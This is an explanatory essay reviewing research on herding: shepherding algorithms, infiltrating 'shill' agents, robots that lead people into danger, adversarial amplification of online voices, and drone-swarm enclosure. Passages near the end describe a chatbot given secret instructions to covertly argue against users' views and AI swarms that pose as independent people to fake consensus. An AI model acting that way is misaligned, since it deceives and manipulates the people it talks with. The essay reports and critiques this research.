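Some randomness helps a herder. Strömbom and colleagues added noise to their shepherd's movements to keep it from getting stuck in deadlocks. Larger errors are harmful, but *Disturbances in Influence of a Shepherding Agent* (2020) found that disturbing the shepherd's effect on the sheep did more damage than disturbing what it sensed. Large enough sensing errors can still make herding fail. When Li and colleagues rounded their shepherds' angles slightly, little changed, but with coarse rounding the shepherds broke up the flocks they were supposed to gather.

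In *Path Planning for Shepherding a Swarm in a Cluttered Environment* (2020), obstacles repel sheep much as the sheepdog does, so a wall beside the route also pushes the flock, in ways the shepherd can't control. A shepherd that heads straight for the driving point ignores this effect. It needs to plan a path for the flock as well as for itself. The paper also points out that the sheep and dog in Strömbom's model always move at fixed speeds, so the model cannot show what happens when a dog approaches more aggressively.

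The most basic assumption is that targets flee. Animals can get used to a robot and stop moving away, and some may start to follow it. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) tested the 2014 algorithm on groups of 46 in which some agents were attracted to the shepherd instead of repelled. The algorithm delivered the whole group only when every agent fled, because a follower keeps moving towards the shepherd and prevents it from staying behind the flock.

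One proposed remedy is a shepherd that watches the nearest agent. If that agent is coming closer, the shepherd walks to the goal and leads it there. Otherwise, the shepherd herds as before. In simulation, this brought every agent to the goal whatever the mix of followers and fleers, and it also worked, given enough time, when agents changed their behaviour at random. But every simulated agent either fled or followed. An animal that has learned that a robot is harmless may do neither, and then the robot can neither drive nor lead it.

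## Leading and luring a group from inside

Some slaughterhouses keep a "Judas sheep" that walks in ahead of new arrivals, which follow it because sheep tend to follow one another. A dog could also drive them in, but only while they feared it. A herder that the group mistakes for a member attracts the others instead of repelling them, so it still works after they get used to it.

### A few members that know the way

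The standard account of leadership from inside a group comes from Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*. They simulated groups in which a few animals know which way to go and the others cannot tell who knows. Every animal first works out a social direction from rules like Reynolds's: separation if any neighbour is too close, and otherwise cohesion and alignment. Uninformed animals simply go that way. An informed animal adds a preference of its own:

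new direction = social direction + ω × preferred direction

The model then rescales the result to an arrow of length one. Suppose the neighbours' influence points to 0° and the food is at 90°. The informed animal heads towards 27° when ω is 0.5, 45° when ω is 1, and 63° when ω is 2. This is much like the blend in the smoky-room simulation, except that only some animals have a direction of their own.

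An animal that wants company on its way to food has to compromise on its heading, because going straight there would soon take it out of its neighbours' sight. *Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes this compromise as a way to keep influencing neighbours without taking a heading too extreme to work in the long run.

Couzin and colleagues found that larger groups need a smaller proportion of informed animals to guide them. Rough arithmetic suggests why. If each uninformed animal's heading is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction, a hundred of them typically add up to a length of about 10, which ten informed animals heading the same way can match. Ten thousand add up to only about 100, so a hundred informed animals are enough, and the required share drops from 10% to 1%. The real model is more complicated because each animal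 sees only those nearby.

The arithmetic also depends on the uninformed animals having no preference. If a tenth of the group wanted to go the opposite way, their preferred directions would not cancel out, and the informed animals would have to make up about a tenth of the group too, whatever its size. A small minority is therefore much less useful to an adversary when the targets have a destination of their own.

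### An extra agent in a flock nobody can reprogram

Han, Li and Guo (2006) used a method they called "soft control" to steer a flock without changing its members' rules. They added one agent that the others treat as a member, and called it a shill, after the swindler's accomplice who poses as an ordinary customer. Fu and colleagues explain that this shill has unlimited speed, and that it flies from agent to agent, correcting their headings one at a time, which leaves them all facing the right way but out of contact with each other. They consider such speed unrealistic and suspect that agents that move like the others would succeed more often in practice.

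In principle, an agent can lead the group while moving at an ordinary speed. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) proved that if one agent keeps a fixed heading, all the others eventually adopt it, as long as the agents are linked often enough, directly or through others. This happens because the others keep averaging their headings with their neighbours' while the leader's stays the same.

A shill can turn a group only while it stays within range of the others. In the model that Fu and colleagues used, an ordinary agent turns halfway towards the average heading of its neighbours at each step. Suppose five agents and a shill are flying east in a tight bunch when the shill turns north. Each agent has four neighbours flying east and one flying north, so their average heading is 18° north of east and the agent turns 9°. The difference in heading between the agents and the shill then shrinks by a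 tenth at every step. With fifty agents, it shrinks by only a hundredth. The shill is also flying away from the group, as agents in this model cover 0.7 units per step and respond only to others within 10 units. The group of five comes within 5° of north before the shill is out of range, but the group of fifty turns less than 10°.

Earlier work by Genter and Stone mostly avoided this problem by using small, crowded spaces, where an influencing agent that lost one flock soon met another. They compared several kinds of influencing agent, the simplest of which just faces the goal direction. Another overcorrects, so that its heading and its neighbours' average heading combine to point at the goal. If the neighbours are flying east and the goal is north, it flies north-west. The more elaborate agents, which worked best in crowded spaces, test many headings in a one-step simulation and pick the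 one that turns their neighbours furthest towards the goal, either alone or in pairs.

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a much emptier space. If 300 ordinary agents were spread evenly, each would have about 17 others in range in the old setting and about 0.1 in the new one. When 50 influencing agents were added, the earlier ranking reversed, and the elaborate agents took longer than the simple ones to get half of the flock to face the same way. This happened because the heading that turns neighbours fastest usually takes the influencing agent away from them.

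The fastest approach was what Fu and colleagues call "follow-then-influence". The influencing agents begin as ordinary members and join whatever small flocks form. Once they are collectively connected to enough agents, they all face one direction and hold it. This was a couple of hundred steps faster than the next best behaviour. Switching to one of the cleverer behaviours in the second stage instead took almost ten times as long.

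But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the other influencing agents had to turn the flock to a direction chosen in advance, while these adopted the average heading of the agents they had already joined. That goal is easier, and it is of little use to anyone who wants the flock to go somewhere in particular. One agent in seven was an influencing agent, which is a high proportion. Preliminary tests also suggested that the patient approach does worse than the fast ones in crowded spaces.

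Fu and colleagues also tested an open plane, where agents that fly off are lost for good. Influencing agents kept far more of the other agents by travelling with them than by trying to circle in place. Influencing agents that waited in a wide ring outside the group did worst. By the time the other agents reached the ring, they had formed flocks, which were harder to turn, and many slipped through the gaps.

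All this makes a sparse group harder to lead, but it also makes a patient infiltrator hard to detect. During the first stage, the infiltrator follows exactly the same rule as the other agents, so its movements don't distinguish it from them.

### A pusher behind and shills in front

Robots need not flock, so a herder may have no bunch to drive and no tendency to align that it can exploit. In 2019, two roboticists tried combining driving and luring on such a team. They wanted to know how a rival could move a team of robots to a place where it would be at a disadvantage, for example in robot football or a military operation, and ultimately how a team could resist.

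Each target begins by wandering near its starting point and ignoring the herders. It counts the agents it can see urging it to move, along with any other targets already moving. When the count reaches the target's threshold, it heads for the nearest shill within 10 metres and keeps away from the pusher. It also avoids collisions and wobbles a little at random. The idea of a threshold comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on when people join a crowd.

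The shills wander among the targets until the pusher starts its approach. They then head for the goal, 200 metres away, while making a call that attracts the targets. The pusher aims for a point 6 metres behind the centre of the targets it can see. The table shows the average share of targets that reached the goal within 2,000 time steps, over 20 trials for each combination.

| Herders | 4 targets, open ground | 4 targets, large obstacle | 12 targets, open ground | 12 targets, large obstacle |
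|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One shill only | 21% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Three shills only | 25% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Pusher and one shill | 100% | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Pusher and two shills | 93% | 58% | 58% | 44% |

The combination clearly beat either method alone. The pusher by itself split the targets up and then got stuck among them, pulled equally in several directions. It was a weak baseline because, unlike Strömbom's shepherd, it had no rule for collecting strays. The shills by themselves probably failed because they did not wait for the targets. A target that fell more than 10 metres behind was no longer attracted to them, and nothing pushed it from behind.

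Adding more shills helped surprisingly little. Each target follows the nearest shill, so two shills can pull a small group apart. When all four targets arrived, one shill got them there faster than two, except around the large obstacle, where all the agents got stuck. With twelve targets, the group always split, and the herders never delivered all twelve.

These settings hardly tested the thresholds, which could have been the most interesting part. Half of the targets had a threshold of 1 and half had a threshold of 2, so any target that saw a pusher and one shill was ready to go. Raising the threshold looks like an obvious defence because it would force the attacker to bring more shills, but it would also make the team slower to respond to a genuine alarm. The researchers give countermeasures as their purpose, but they had only worked on the attack so far.

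They also ran the behaviours on real robots, using three targets and one trial each with zero, one and two shills. Without a shill, the group split and the pusher eventually delivered only one robot to the goal. With one or two shills, all three targets moved there smoothly. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the robots behaved much as the simulation had predicted.

### Leading some and driving the rest

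The pusher and the shills could divide the work because every target responded to both. A lone herder has to choose between leading and driving when some agents approach it and others flee. Under the lead-or-herd algorithm that Strömbom and colleagues published in February 2026, the herder leads whenever the nearest agent is coming closer and drives otherwise. Some ants do something similar when they move nest, leading nestmates that will follow and carrying the rest.

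The herder doesn't need to know which agents are followers, but it does need to know every agent's position. Looking only at the nearest agent is a sensible shortcut because followers approach the herder and other agents flee, so a follower usually ends up nearest. In a mixed group, the herder first leads the followers to the goal, then goes back for the others.

The algorithm's success with mixed groups held across 11 mixtures, from no followers to all followers, with 100 trials of up to 6,000 time steps at each. Pure driving fails if any agent is a follower. Pure leading took the followers to the goal but left the rest behind, so it brought in the whole group only when every agent was a follower.

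When agents kept changing their minds, the herder's success depended on how often they switched and how much time it had. When each agent had a 1% chance of switching at every step, some agent in the group switched about every other step, and the herder still finished within the time limit. At higher rates, it ran out of time more often. With no limit, it always succeeded, even when each agent's chance of switching was 50% per step. It took around 20,000 steps or fewer on average, though a few runs took far longer.

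The algorithm works regardless of why an agent approaches. Seabirds sometimes mob drones to chase them away, and Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a drone could use this behavior to lead the birds somewhere else.

### People who follow a mistaken robot

Simulated followers always follow because they are programmed to, whereas people can refuse but may still follow a robot they have seen fail. In 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reported an experiment in which 26 people followed a robot in an ordinary task and then faced artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot in the staged emergency, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. CBS News reports that people were less inclined to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, and that the researchers think people saw the robot as an authority figure.

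In a larger experiment, reported in December 2026, researchers at the University of California, Merced, made the danger far more obvious. They put about 300 students into a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory. 홍 (2026) describes the procedure in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the Korean news site Insight. A guide robot took two wrong turns and admitted each mistake. Then a fire or a shooting began. In the fire, students smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt warm air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow.

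Across the two scenarios, 59% of the students walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with one that did not look human. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also stresses that the students had already seen the robot get lost.

홍 reports that when the robot lost power and stopped guiding the students, all of them immediately fled or hid. They evidently recognised the danger and could find safety without help, which suggests they had not been treating the situation as a game. However, a robot in a university experiment has the experimenters' apparent approval, so some students may have followed it because they trusted the university more than the machine.

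The scenarios resemble those in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022). UC Merced's *How I AI* describes Holbrook's laboratory there as studying how people respond to a humanoid robot in these two emergencies. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues chose virtual reality because staging such crises for real would be too difficult, and because it lets them measure things like how far people stay from the robot.

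Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly in virtual and real evacuations. In *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, people in a real building and in a virtual version of it heard a fire alarm while a robot tried to lead them past nearer, more familiar exits to a distant one. Their exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were closely similar in both settings. However, the test used an alarm, and people may respond differently when a robot leads them towards visible flames.

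People seem to have followed these robots because they assumed the robots knew something. Nobody mistook them for fellow evacuees, as they might a shill. Looking human still made the robots more influential, and students who liked robots were more likely to follow them into danger. The UC Merced researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them more eager to rely on others, which is dangerous when they regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

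Unlike the simulated shills, a guide can also use words. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot's directions if it explained them. A false explanation might well work too, which would let a single herder draw people away from a crowd without infiltrating it.

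## Adversarial herding by amplifying chosen voices

A herder that controls how far members' voices carry can steer a group without joining it, as a shill must, or talking to it, as a guide robot must. It picks a member and makes everyone else hear that member above their neighbours. Feldman and colleagues simulated this kind of steering in 2018 and called it adversarial herding.

They preferred the name "adversarial herding" to "information warfare", which others were using for campaigns such as Russia's during the 2016 American election. They argue that war is a conflict between organised sides, whereas in herding one entity causes "many unwilling or unwitting entities to move in a desired direction". The new name seems to better describe what happens to people who pass on a troll's post, since they belong to no army and don't know that anyone is steering them.

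### The buffalo jump

Herding can be open, as with a sheepdog, or deceptive. Feldman and colleagues illustrate deceptive herding with the buffalo jump, a cliff over which Native American hunters lured and drove herds of bison. The hunters only had to start the herd running toward the cliff, and its own momentum carried it over. Such a cliff is called a pishkun, which Feldman and colleagues spell "Pishkin". They use "Pishkin effect" to mean runaway polarisation that an adversary starts and the group then sustains.

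Unlike the hunters, who chose the cliff, Feldman's herders amplify whatever positions already exist. The paper states that they aim to increase polarisation, not to move the group in a particular direction, which contradicts the "desired direction" in its own definition. The simulated herders don't need to choose a direction because any direction takes the group over an edge if the group holds it for long enough. In the herding runs, an agent that crosses the edge disappears, and a new one starts at a random place with a random heading and speed. Someone who only wants a country to quarrel may not need to choose a direction either, but someone who wants a particular candidate to win does.

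### Making one agent louder

In the basic model, an agent's influence on another falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at the social influence horizon, r. The herder raises the chosen agent's weight to w′ and its horizon to r′. The weight represents trolls and bots repeating what the agent says, and the horizon represents their reach. Feldman and colleagues have in mind false accounts that each look like a trustworthy neighbour, but one distant operator runs them all.

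Suppose an agent at the centre of the space has a horizon of 0.4 and one neighbour, 0.1 units away and heading at 0°. The neighbour's influence is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. Another agent, 5 units away and heading at 90°, would normally have no influence. If the herder gives it a weight of 10 and a horizon of 20, its influence is 10 × (1 − 5/20) = 7.5. The agent at the centre now aims for 84° and almost ignores its neighbour. The paper does not give its values for w′ and r′, so the 10 and 20 used here are only illustrative.

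This calculation follows Feldman and colleagues' description in words because their printed formula applies the weights incorrectly, as well as using the wrong divisor. The formula multiplies each agent's coordinates by its weight before measuring distance, so the amplified agent above would count as 50 units away instead of 5, and its influence would be 1 − 50/20, which is negative.

The experiments used such short horizons that the amplified voice had few neighbours to compete with. If 100 agents are scattered over the starting square, the chance that an agent has anyone in range is about 3% at a horizon of 0.1, 12% at 0.2 and 40% at 0.4. At first, the amplified voice was probably the only one most agents heard. The runs therefore show how a loud voice affects agents that hear almost nobody else, and are much weaker evidence of how it would affect a person who hears from many friends.

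### Three ways to choose the voice

Feldman and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which agent to amplify. They compared the results with those from unherded populations at the same horizons, which flocked but did not stampede.

| Agent amplified | What it represents | How alike the paths became | Once agents began crossing the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random agent throughout | Bots backing one person over a long period | Least | The stampede ended soon after the amplified agent disappeared |
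| Whichever agent is nearest the average heading | Bots reposting people who suit the adversary | In between | The stampede continued as new agents replaced the old |
| A new random agent each time | No known technique | Most | The tendency to stampede remained, but it was unfocused and slow to rebuild |

At a horizon of 0.1, herding made the agents cluster more, but the paper counts this as only partial herding. At 0.2 and 0.4 it produced tight stampedes, and the results varied much less. The three rules came in the same order in both cases.

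The researchers were surprised that constantly changing the amplified agent polarised the population most. They explain that when every agent takes a turn at being heard, the whole population has a high "effective" horizon. Agents steer only part of the way towards each new voice, so over time they follow roughly the average of the voices they have heard. Amplifying the agent nearest the average heading gives everyone similar information in one step. In both cases, agents that can barely see their neighbours learn which way the whole population is going. An ordinary stampede at the largest horizon was still tighter, with an average path difference about half that of the most tightly herded population.

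The poor result for the fixed agent is odd, because Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved that a single agent with a constant heading can eventually turn all the others. The fixed agent may have done badly mainly because it led the group to the edge and disappeared, and the others then went back to flocking. If so, the ranking partly reflects how long each kind of amplification lasted. The control runs also seem to have had a barrier that reflected agents instead of replacing them. That difference probably doesn't explain the clustering, since a replacement starts at a random place, which should make paths less alike.

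According to the paper, the rule that polarised agents most doesn't match anything a real adversary is known to do. Amplifying the agent nearest the average does match a known tactic, and it looks more dangerous. Each replacement agent joined the stampede and ran for the edge in turn, so no particular member was needed to keep it going. Banning the amplified account would achieve little, because the herder would just amplify the next most typical member, so a defender would have to stop the amplification itself.

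Stopping the amplification might be enough to end the stampede, despite the claim that it is self-sustaining. The paper reports no run in which the herder stops amplifying. The closest thing to a test is the disappearance of the fixed agent, after which the stampede soon ended.

Feldman and colleagues also used amplification to drive two separate populations apart. In the second population, they amplified the agent whose heading was closest to the opposite of the first population's, and the two groups moved off in opposite directions. They compare this to Russian accounts that joined both sides of the Black Lives Matter and Blue Lives Matter argument on Twitter. But the simulation starts with two populations, so it shows only how an adversary might widen an existing division, not create one.

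### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote. They collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed.

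The Russian posts reached many people, but very unevenly. The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one in their timelines, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline had about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who probably supported Donald Trump already. In the simulation, by contrast, the amplified agent has a very long reach and no news media to compete with.

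Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Their best estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a plausible range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards.

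These limits rule out a large effect but not a small one. The paper compares its result with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which it calls his closest. But he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, which is well inside the range, though he would still have won the presidency without Michigan. The study was also observational. The Agency presumably chose its audience, and users chose whom to follow, so people with many Russian posts in their timelines differed from other users in other ways. Comparing each person's answers before and after the campaign removes only the differences that stayed constant.

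The study is also a poor test of amplification, because it counts only posts that originated with the Russian accounts. If bots repost an ordinary American's post until it becomes popular, the count misses their part in spreading it. In most of the exposure that Eady and colleagues did find, ordinary users amplified the Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that people followed.

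Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. A study of individual voters on Twitter can't measure that damage to trust in elections, and it can't cover other platforms or the hacking of emails.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

An experimenter who controls the source of the messages can decide at random who receives them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app, which 3,160 registered voters used normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was instructed to mention the subject in passing, only where it fitted, and at most once in a relevant conversation.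 The other voters kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument's effect equals about 1 percentage point (plausibly from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation's equals about 21 points (17 to 25).

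Basic income seldom came up, which is part of the explanation. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's app, but by the end 40% had never encountered it. They had picked basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, so a herder trying to shift views on abortion would have had far fewer opportunities.

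Rarity is only part of the explanation. The estimated effect on people who received a covert argument was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift more. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A passing remark gives AI no chance to produce a lot of information quickly, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that this ability was largely why AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers.

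The tenfold gap may exaggerate the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, but this comparison wasn't randomised. In an earlier test on the same app, the effect of a chatbot that praised social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks.

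Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued harder might persuade more people, but its influence would be easier to detect.

The experiment had a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, so it could detect effects far smaller than the 0.2 that Eady and colleagues could rule out. But each participant talked alone with something they knew to be a program. Nobody saw a crowd of apparent equals shifting toward the same view, and the experiment did not record whether participants went on to persuade their friends. It therefore provides good evidence about covert argument by one voice, but little about a herder that relies on people following each other.

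### Swarms of artificial people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with false crowds in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, and adapt to responses as they arrive. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. In a related essay, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write that a swarm acts "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism". Feldman's herder acts like a megaphone because it makes an existing voice louder, whereas a swarm adds new members, as a shill does, and can make them appear to agree independently.

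This appearance of independence can be very persuasive. An undecided person who combined opinions as Torney's agents do, and trusted each stranger to be right 60% of the time, would be 88% confident once five strangers agreed. If one operator runs all five accounts, their agreement is worth no more than one stranger's opinion, so the person should be at most 60% confident. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to plant the same view in communities that otherwise disagree, producing a "synthetic consensus" that appears to cross political lines.

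Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional. They cite the findings on the 2016 Russian campaign to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to revise their methods. AI would make the work cheaper, but Eady and colleagues found other obstacles. The posts mostly reached people who already agreed, and they had to compete with far more news. Schroeder and colleagues in effect reply that swarms could map social networks and tailor their appeals to each community. This is plausible, but the experiments on people described here have not tested it.

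Two sceptical essays from later in 2026 bear on this argument, though neither is a direct reply to it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. This is a fair point about persuasive chatbots, but it is weaker against swarms, because a successful swarm would look like ordinary public opinion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also doubts that the ability to persuade translates easily into influence. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Creating a false consensus is manipulation, so AI's success in open debate is not good evidence that this tactic would work.

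In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, language models playing particular people predicted which social media posts Serbian participants would react to, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that even weak prediction could be useful to someone running thousands of agents, since the method needs no training data. However, predicting what people like is much easier than changing what they think. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still called swarms "a plausible near-future escalation".

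A direct test would require researchers to deceive whole communities. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) say that little is known about the large-scale effects of manipulation because such experiments raise ethical problems, so they used a simulation instead. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend simulating swarms, to test detectors and to find the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. Simulation is better suited to testing detectors, because researchers can run a real detector on simulated traffic. To measure persuasive power, they must first write a rule for how people respond to a crowd, and the result will depend heavily on that rule, as it does in Feldman's model.

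Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor for coordinated accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. This should work particularly well against amplification, because the person whose posts the bots repeat may be sincere and even correct, and only the apparent support is false. But real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of coordinated posts, and attackers could train a swarm to imitate those campaigns.

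## Herding a hostile swarm away from a target

Radar can detect a swarm of drones flying towards an airport, but stopping the swarm is harder, because ramming drones or shooting them down over a city endangers the people below. Vishnu Chipade and Dimitra Panagou, engineers at the University of Michigan, proposed surrounding such a swarm and moving it somewhere safe. They introduced their method, StringNet herding, in *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment* (2019), and gave a fuller version in *Multi-Agent Planning and Control for Swarm Herding in 2D Obstacle Environments*. In this method, defending drones herd attackers that are trying to reach a protected area.

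### Closing a ring around the attackers

Each defender can connect itself to two neighbours with strings. A string is a straight barrier, such as a rope on a pulley, that stretches up to a maximum length and that no attacker can cross. The method has four phases:

1. Gathering. The defenders fly to positions across the attackers' shortest path to the protected area. They choose a place as far out as possible, provided they can all get there first. Each then connects to the next, which makes an open barrier.
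2. Seeking. If the attackers have left the expected path, the whole formation moves towards them and turns to face them.
3. Enclosing. The ends of the formation swing round behind the attackers and join, making a ring that moves with the centre of the swarm.
4. Herding. The ring moves to a safe area, slowly enough for the attackers inside to keep up.

A program finds the gathering place by testing the middle of the attackers' path, then the middle of whichever half could still contain it, and so on. For each place tested, it assigns defenders to positions so that their total flying time is short and their routes seldom overlap. It also delays some departures to prevent collisions.

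The open barrier was a semicircle at first and a straight line in later versions. Five defenders with 50-metre strings can block 200 metres in a line but only 131 metres in a semicircle, but the semicircle closes into a ring sooner. If the defenders moved directly from a line to a ring, the two at the ends would head for almost the same spot behind the attackers, and the barrier in front would shrink too early. The later versions therefore bend the line into a semicircle first.

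### What the strings replace

Herders that drive their targets by repulsion need to know how those targets react. If the herders expect an attacker to turn away at 30 metres but it turns at 10, it can slip between them. Defenders that use strings need to assume only that attackers avoid collisions, no matter how or when.

Chipade and Panagou show the difference strings make by considering a worst-case attacker, one that ignores the defenders until the last moment at which it can still avoid a crash. In their main simulation, an attacker at full speed can stop within 1.7 metres. Adding the size of the two drones brings this to 2.7 metres, so defenders without strings would have to stay within 5.5 metres of each other to leave no gap. The simulation used five defenders with strings, about 56 metres apart. By the paper's formula, more than forty defenders would have been needed to do the same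 job without strings.

The five defenders herded all six attackers to the safe area. The defenders' top speed was 10.25 metres per second, and the attackers' was 6. In a second run, two attackers strayed too far from the others for the defenders' ring to enclose them, and both reached the protected area.

### What the proofs require

The proofs assume that the defenders are faster than the attackers and that sensors report every attacker's position and velocity. They also assume that the attackers stay within a circle of limited size and avoid the defenders. The proofs exclude starting positions from which the defenders would get stuck, for example because avoiding an obstacle exactly cancels the pull towards their goal. Chipade and Panagou leave identifying all of these positions to future work.

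The attackers must also start far enough away. Chipade, Marella and Panagou (2021), in *Aerial Swarm Defense by StringNet Herding*, give a quick way to check this. Suppose a swarm with a radius of 36 metres is centred 600 metres from the middle of the protected area, and the defenders want to gather 300 metres from the middle. At 6 metres per second, the first attackers could reach that distance in (600 − 36 − 300) / 6 = 44 seconds. If no defender has to fly more than 300 metres, the defenders need about 30 seconds to gather, which leaves 14 seconds to connect the strings. The check is deliberately conservative, so the defenders may still be in time even if the check fails.

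Under these conditions, the defenders are certain to gather in time and eventually enclose the attackers. But Chipade and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show the ring will close before the attackers reach the protected area. This gap is serious because the guarantee of reaching a safe area covers only attackers enclosed in time.

### Attackers that split up

The two attackers that got through had left the group, as any attacker might reasonably do on meeting a barrier. *Multi-Swarm Herding* (2020) dropped the assumption that attackers stay together, and the 2021 paper developed the idea. Whenever a swarm spreads too far, the standard clustering algorithm DBSCAN sorts the attackers into groups linked by chains of close neighbours. The defenders then divide into teams, and each team forms its own ring.

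The definition of "close" ensures that each group is small enough to enclose. Eighteen defenders with 50-metre strings can surround a circle with a radius of about 142 metres. The method multiplies this radius by 2/17 (two divided by one less than the number of attackers), so attackers count as neighbours if they are within 16.7 metres of each other. Five attackers in a line at that spacing would fit in a circle with a radius of about 33 metres, and five defenders can surround a circle with a radius of 34 metres.

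Another program assigns the defenders to groups in a way that minimizes the total distance to the groups' centres. Each team must consist of defenders already next to each other on the string. If ten defenders in a line face two groups of five, the left five must take one group and the right five the other. Otherwise they would have to make new connections in the air, which is possible only when two defenders are close together and flying at almost the same velocity.

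In a simulation with 18 defenders and 18 attackers, five attackers broke away early on, and the remaining 13 split again after two minutes. The defenders formed three rings and herded all the attackers to safe areas. Five defenders could surround six attackers that stayed together, but when attackers may scatter, the method requires at least one defender per attacker. It also assumes that attackers never rejoin and that every group has at least three members, because a ring needs at least three defenders. If the 18 attackers had split into nine pairs, surrounding them would have required 27 defenders.

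Chipade and colleagues also flew real quadrotors in a netted outdoor enclosure, with three defenders and one attacker. The attacker set off towards the protected area, turned away when it detected the defenders, and was inside their ring after about 77 seconds. It reached the safe area after 149 seconds. The paper says that this demonstrates success "in real applications", which overstates the result. The test shows that real drones can fly the planned paths, but the strings existed only in software, so it can't show whether they would stop anything. There was also no room to test gathering or seeking, and a computer on the ground sent commands to all four drones, including the attacker.

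### Over and under the ring

Real attackers could also fly over or under a flat ring. In *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces* (2020), Zhang, Chipade and Panagou replaced the strings with triangular nets, each stretched between three defenders. The defenders form a flat sheet across the attackers' path, bend it into a hemisphere and close it into a ball. They space themselves over the ball as repelling electrons would, as far apart as possible. No simple formula gives the number of defenders required, so a program adds them one at a time until no net has an edge that is too long.

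Enclosing a swarm in three dimensions takes more defenders than in two, and nets instead of strings. Five defenders with 56-metre strings can surround a circle with a radius of 36 metres. To surround a ball of that radius, the paper's rule would allow 12 defenders at the corners of an icosahedron, holding 20 triangular nets with sides of about 51 metres. The nets would have a total area of roughly 22,000 square metres, or three football pitches, yet the model treats their effect on the drones' flight as negligible. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only in simulation.

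### Attackers that do not mind crashing

StringNet works on attackers programmed to avoid their own destruction, but a designer who knows about the defence can remove that caution. In the model, a string still stops a reckless attacker because nothing can cross it. A real string would be held by two small drones and might not stop a third that flew into it at full speed.

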